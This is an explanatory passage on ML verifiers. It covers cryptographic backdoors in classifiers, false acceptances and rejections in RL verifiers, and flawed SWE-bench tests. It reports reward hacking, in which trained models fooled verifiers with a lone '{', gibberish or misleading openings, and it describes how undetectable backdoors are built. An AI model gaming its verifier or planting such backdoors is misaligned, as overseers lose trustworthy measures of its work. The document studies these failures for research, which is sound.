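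The company can build such a backdoor with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, even if they can query both. This method works for any classifier. The bank's test results are still accurate for ordinary applicants, since valid signatures practically never occur by chance, but they don't apply to an applicant who has paid the company for a signature.

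Someone who could examine the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe a second kind of backdoor, in which the dishonest developer uses the agreed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers that the method needs. No efficient test can detect this backdoor, even with access to the complete model and its training data, again under cryptographic assumptions. Their proof covers only certain simple kinds of model, including a network with one hidden layer, and not today's language models.

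A customer may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. One option is to verify that the developer followed the training method and used properly random numbers, but this requires much more computation and works only if the customer can specify the method. Another is to continue training the model for a while, but backdoors based on signatures can survive this. A third is to add random noise to each input, which may destroy the small changes that trigger the backdoor. The customer must know roughly how large those changes can be, and a developer who expects the noise can design the trigger to withstand it.

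## What does a stricter verifier cost?

A developer who finds that a verifier accepts incorrect submissions can add a requirement or raise the score needed to pass. Either change can also cause the verifier to reject correct submissions. Suppose each requirement on a checklist wrongly fails 2% of correct submissions, independently of the others. With ten requirements, 18% of correct submissions fail at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and with twenty, 33% do.

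The table shows a hypothetical grader that scores submissions from 0 to 1. The last two columns cover the case where one submission in five is correct and the developer keeps submitting until one passes.

| Score needed to pass | Wrong submissions accepted | Right submissions rejected | Average tries until one passes | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 5% | 2.0 | 37% |
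| 0.5 | 20% | 12% | 3.0 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 25% | 4.7 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 50% | 8.6 | 86% |

If the developer only wants one good submission, the strictest setting works best, but it takes more computation. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that false acceptances limit accuracy however many tries a developer allows, while a verifier whose only errors are false rejections still approaches perfect accuracy, but more slowly.

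If a model in training writes eight answers to a hard problem and the verifier wrongly rejects the only right one, all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A better test can sometimes reduce one error with little effect on the other, as Shi and colleagues' extra inputs for programming contests did.

### Right answers in an unexpected format

Verifiers for mathematics usually extract the final answer and compare it with a reference answer by fixed rules. They can reject a correct answer because it is written as an inequality and the reference as an interval, or because one of the two contains words.

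In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of about 250,000 problems four times. A widely used rule-based verifier marked 226,000 of the answers wrong, but two language models agreed that 87,000 of these were right. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. The wrongly rejected answers were therefore 38.5% of those the verifier marked wrong, and less than a tenth of the roughly one million the model wrote. The paper's summary mistakenly gives the result as over 38% of the model's responses.

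The rate of wrong rejections was higher, at about 20% of all answers, when Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 difficult problems. Early in training, the verifier found no right answer to half of the problems, while the language models found none for only 35%. So for 15% of the problems, the model being trained had found a right answer at least once but got no credit.

Many wrongful rejections have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection had to be a mistake. Four common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop could be enough to make it reject a correct answer. These percentages are not error rates for real answers, because models don't write every variant equally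 often.

One of Xin's verifiers also shows how a more lenient rule can accept wrong answers. To allow for rounding, it accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so 10,001 passes when the reference is 10,000. The verifier rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more.

### Why a more accurate verifier can be easier to exploit

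Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, compared rule-based verifiers with language models used as verifiers. Three rule-based verifiers were right over 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average. They rejected more right answers when the answers came from stronger models. A language model can accept equivalent answers that the rules reject, such as 0.5π and 90° for an angle.

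Model-based verifiers often err towards accepting wrong answers. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of about 4,000 science and mathematics questions, general-purpose models recognised more varied answers but were more likely to accept wrong ones. Models trained as verifiers were more accurate overall but missed some right answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note exceptions in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies. One learned reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

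Huang and colleagues combined the approaches by having a small language model re-examine only the answers that the rules rejected. A model trained with this hybrid verifier averaged 58.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for one trained with rules alone. They then fine-tuned the small verifier, which raised its precision on the rejected answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

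But training against the improved verifier collapsed. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an independent judge, found no such improvement. The model had learned to reply with a single character, such as "{", or with long gibberish.

The accuracy test had missed this because it used ordinary answers, none of which was just a bracket. Suppose verifier A accepts 10% of wrong answers at random, while verifier B accepts only 2% of ordinary wrong answers but always accepts "{". On 1,000 ordinary wrong answers, A makes about 100 mistakes and B about 20. In training, though, a model can earn full reward from B every time by writing "{", while no wrong answer reliably fools A. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes training as a search for inputs where the score is wrong, so one rare fault is enough to make a verifier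 fail in training.

Fine-tuning a verifier on ordinary answers can make it worse at judging strange ones. Huang and colleagues attacked their verifiers with misleading openings, such as a statement that an AI assistant knows the answer is correct. These openings fooled the small verifier 21.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 35.0% after, though gibberish fooled it less often after fine-tuning. An accurate verifier can also be hard to fool. xVerify-3B was more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier, and none of the six main kinds of attack fooled it more than about 1% of the time. It gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, which may leave an attacker less to disrupt.

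Developers can also train a verifier on the tricks they discover. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse the tricks had caused. A fresh search still found tricks that fooled the retrained verifiers 9% to 31% of the time.

### Tests that demand unstated details

In programming, false rejections often come from tests written for one particular solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

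In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task is to make a diagram tool display Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that comes from the developers' fix and never appears in the task description. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behavior.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs in one function at the same time. The task describes one bug, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed only that one and failed.

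Tests like these can reward a model for having seen the solution before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

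OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are also broken. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that those models pass anyway, perhaps because some of the tests check too little.

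Many of the benchmark's tests are too strict, but others are too lenient. In 9.4% of tasks, inadequate tests were the engineers' most common choice for the main fault, and Yao and colleagues' audit also found many passing solutions that violated a stated requirement. Simply making the tests stricter or more lenient would fix one problem and worsen the other.

### Which error does more harm in training?

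Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, conclude that false rejections do more harm than false acceptances. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Their verifier was perfect except that it wrongly rejected each right answer with probability p and wrongly accepted each wrong answer with probability x. They tried every combination of six values for each, from 0 to 50%, and summarised the results with an equation. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was

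accuracy ≈ −0.936x² − 1.052p² − 1.978xp + 0.565x + 0.577p + c

where c depends only on how many answers the model writes per problem. The equation gives weak support for their conclusion. The first three terms are close to −(x + p)², and the next two are close to 0.57(x + p), so what matters is almost entirely the sum of the two error rates. That fits the analysis in *Rate or Fate?*, where the strength of the learning signal is J = 1 − x − p.

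The table shows what the equations for both models predict when the verifier makes only one kind of error. The figures are differences in final accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using a perfect verifier.

| Error rate | 1.5B, false acceptances | 1.5B, false rejections | 0.5B, false acceptances | 0.5B, false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4.7 | +4.7 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| 30% | +8.5 | +7.8 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
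| 50% | +4.9 | +2.6 | −14.1 | −9.7 |

At high error rates, false rejections harm the larger model slightly more than false acceptances do, but false acceptances harm the smaller model more at every rate. The predicted gains are hard to believe, since they imply that training with a verifier that makes many errors works better than training with a perfect one. A quadratic can't describe accuracy that stays level and then drops sharply, so it may overestimate accuracy in between. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting only once and advise caution about the best settings.

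In other experiments with random errors, by contrast, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) averaged three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks. The model scored 48.4 with a perfect verifier, 47.8 with 10% false rejections and 46.8 with 10% false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming result in which false acceptances were also more harmful at the same value of J.

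Arunkumar and colleagues found that optimistic verifiers do more damage than pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking. This doesn't directly contradict Mitsuhashi and colleagues, because the experiments tested different things.

One difference is whether the model could exploit the verifier's errors. When a verifier accepts wrong answers at random 30% of the time, a wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.3 and a right one earns 1, so answering correctly is still the best strategy. In the gatekeeper task, a padded explanation could earn the full reward every time.

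The units also differ, since Mitsuhashi and colleagues compare equal rates of wrong verdicts and Arunkumar and colleagues compare equal amounts of misranking. At Arunkumar and colleagues' 15% noise level, each of ten features had a separate 15% chance of being misread. About 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰) therefore had at least one misread feature, so that noise level can't be compared with 15% of verdicts being wrong.

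Consistent false rejections are usually less dangerous than consistent false acceptances. Egashira and colleagues found that consistent false rejections had effects similar to those of random noise. A model can sometimes work around them. In one case, a verifier rejected answers in English and the model began to answer in Chinese. A developer who can't avoid both kinds of error therefore has good reason to be strict where a model could learn to trigger a false acceptance, and Arunkumar and colleagues recommend leaning pessimistic. If the errors are random, there is much less reason to reject correct answers for the sake of strictness.

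### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in what they cost and in how they affect right answers.

| Remedy | Labels or human work | Computation | Effect on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added tests | A reference solution, and review of unclear cases | Writing and running the tests | Loses those that lack an unstated detail |
| Penalty for surplus content | A way to tell which parts matter | From very little to an exhaustive search | Can discourage useful detail |
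| Invariance check | None, if the rewriting is sure to preserve meaning | Low | Loses some if the rewriting changes the meaning |
| Second model for rejected answers | None for each new answer | 6% to 26% more training time | Recovers some, but may accept wrong ones too |
| Human audit of a sample | Several experts per case | Low | Can reveal which ones the verifier loses |

Language models can write extra tests cheaply, but many are faulty. According to Gupta and Joshi, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair the tasks in Rajan's audit were defective and rejected even the reference patch. Running each new test on the reference solution catches this mistake, and an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. But this check misses tests that are too narrow. For example, a test that requires a function called `get_annotation` passes on the developers' patch, which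 has that function, but would reject a correct solution that uses another name. Catching such a test requires a second correct solution written differently.

Penalising surplus content requires a way to identify it. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding precision to any reward based on sufficiency or recall. In their task, a computer can find which features matter by checking up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of features for each decision. The number doubles with every added feature, so 30 features would give over a billion sets. For most tasks, a person or model has to judge what is surplus, and may penalise a remark that makes a proof easier to follow. Penalising length alone is easier but can favour omissions, just as testing neuron labels on generated text can favour labels that are too narrow.

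Invariance checks are among the remedies that need the least compute and labour. Xin's audit produced 307,420 verdicts on ordinary processors without any human labels, and fixing how a verifier handles spaces and full stops adds almost no false acceptances. Helff and colleagues apply the same idea to submissions instead of verifiers with their renamed train puzzles. However, someone has to design a suitable transformation for each kind of task.

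Asking a second model about rejected answers makes training slower. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV's small verifier adds 6% to the time per training step and raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points, while Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier adds 25.7% to training time. Gupta and Joshi also note that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

More computation can partly make up for a bad verifier. In Mitsuhashi and colleagues' experiments, the larger model did better with 64 answers per problem and a verifier with 30% errors of both kinds than with four answers per problem and a perfect verifier.

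A perfect verifier helps, but a developer may need to use it often. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth training step, models that would have stopped improving only learned more slowly. To prevent collapse, Egashira and colleagues had to use it at every second step. Moya and colleagues' audit correction can work with labels for only some of the accepted answers, at least when the wrong ones all involve the same trick.

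Human audits can find both kinds of error, including requirements that nobody wrote down, but they take the most labour. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, or 1,430 reviews in total. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, or about 5,100 reviews, to remove those with unfair tests. The 2026 audit still found dozens of them.
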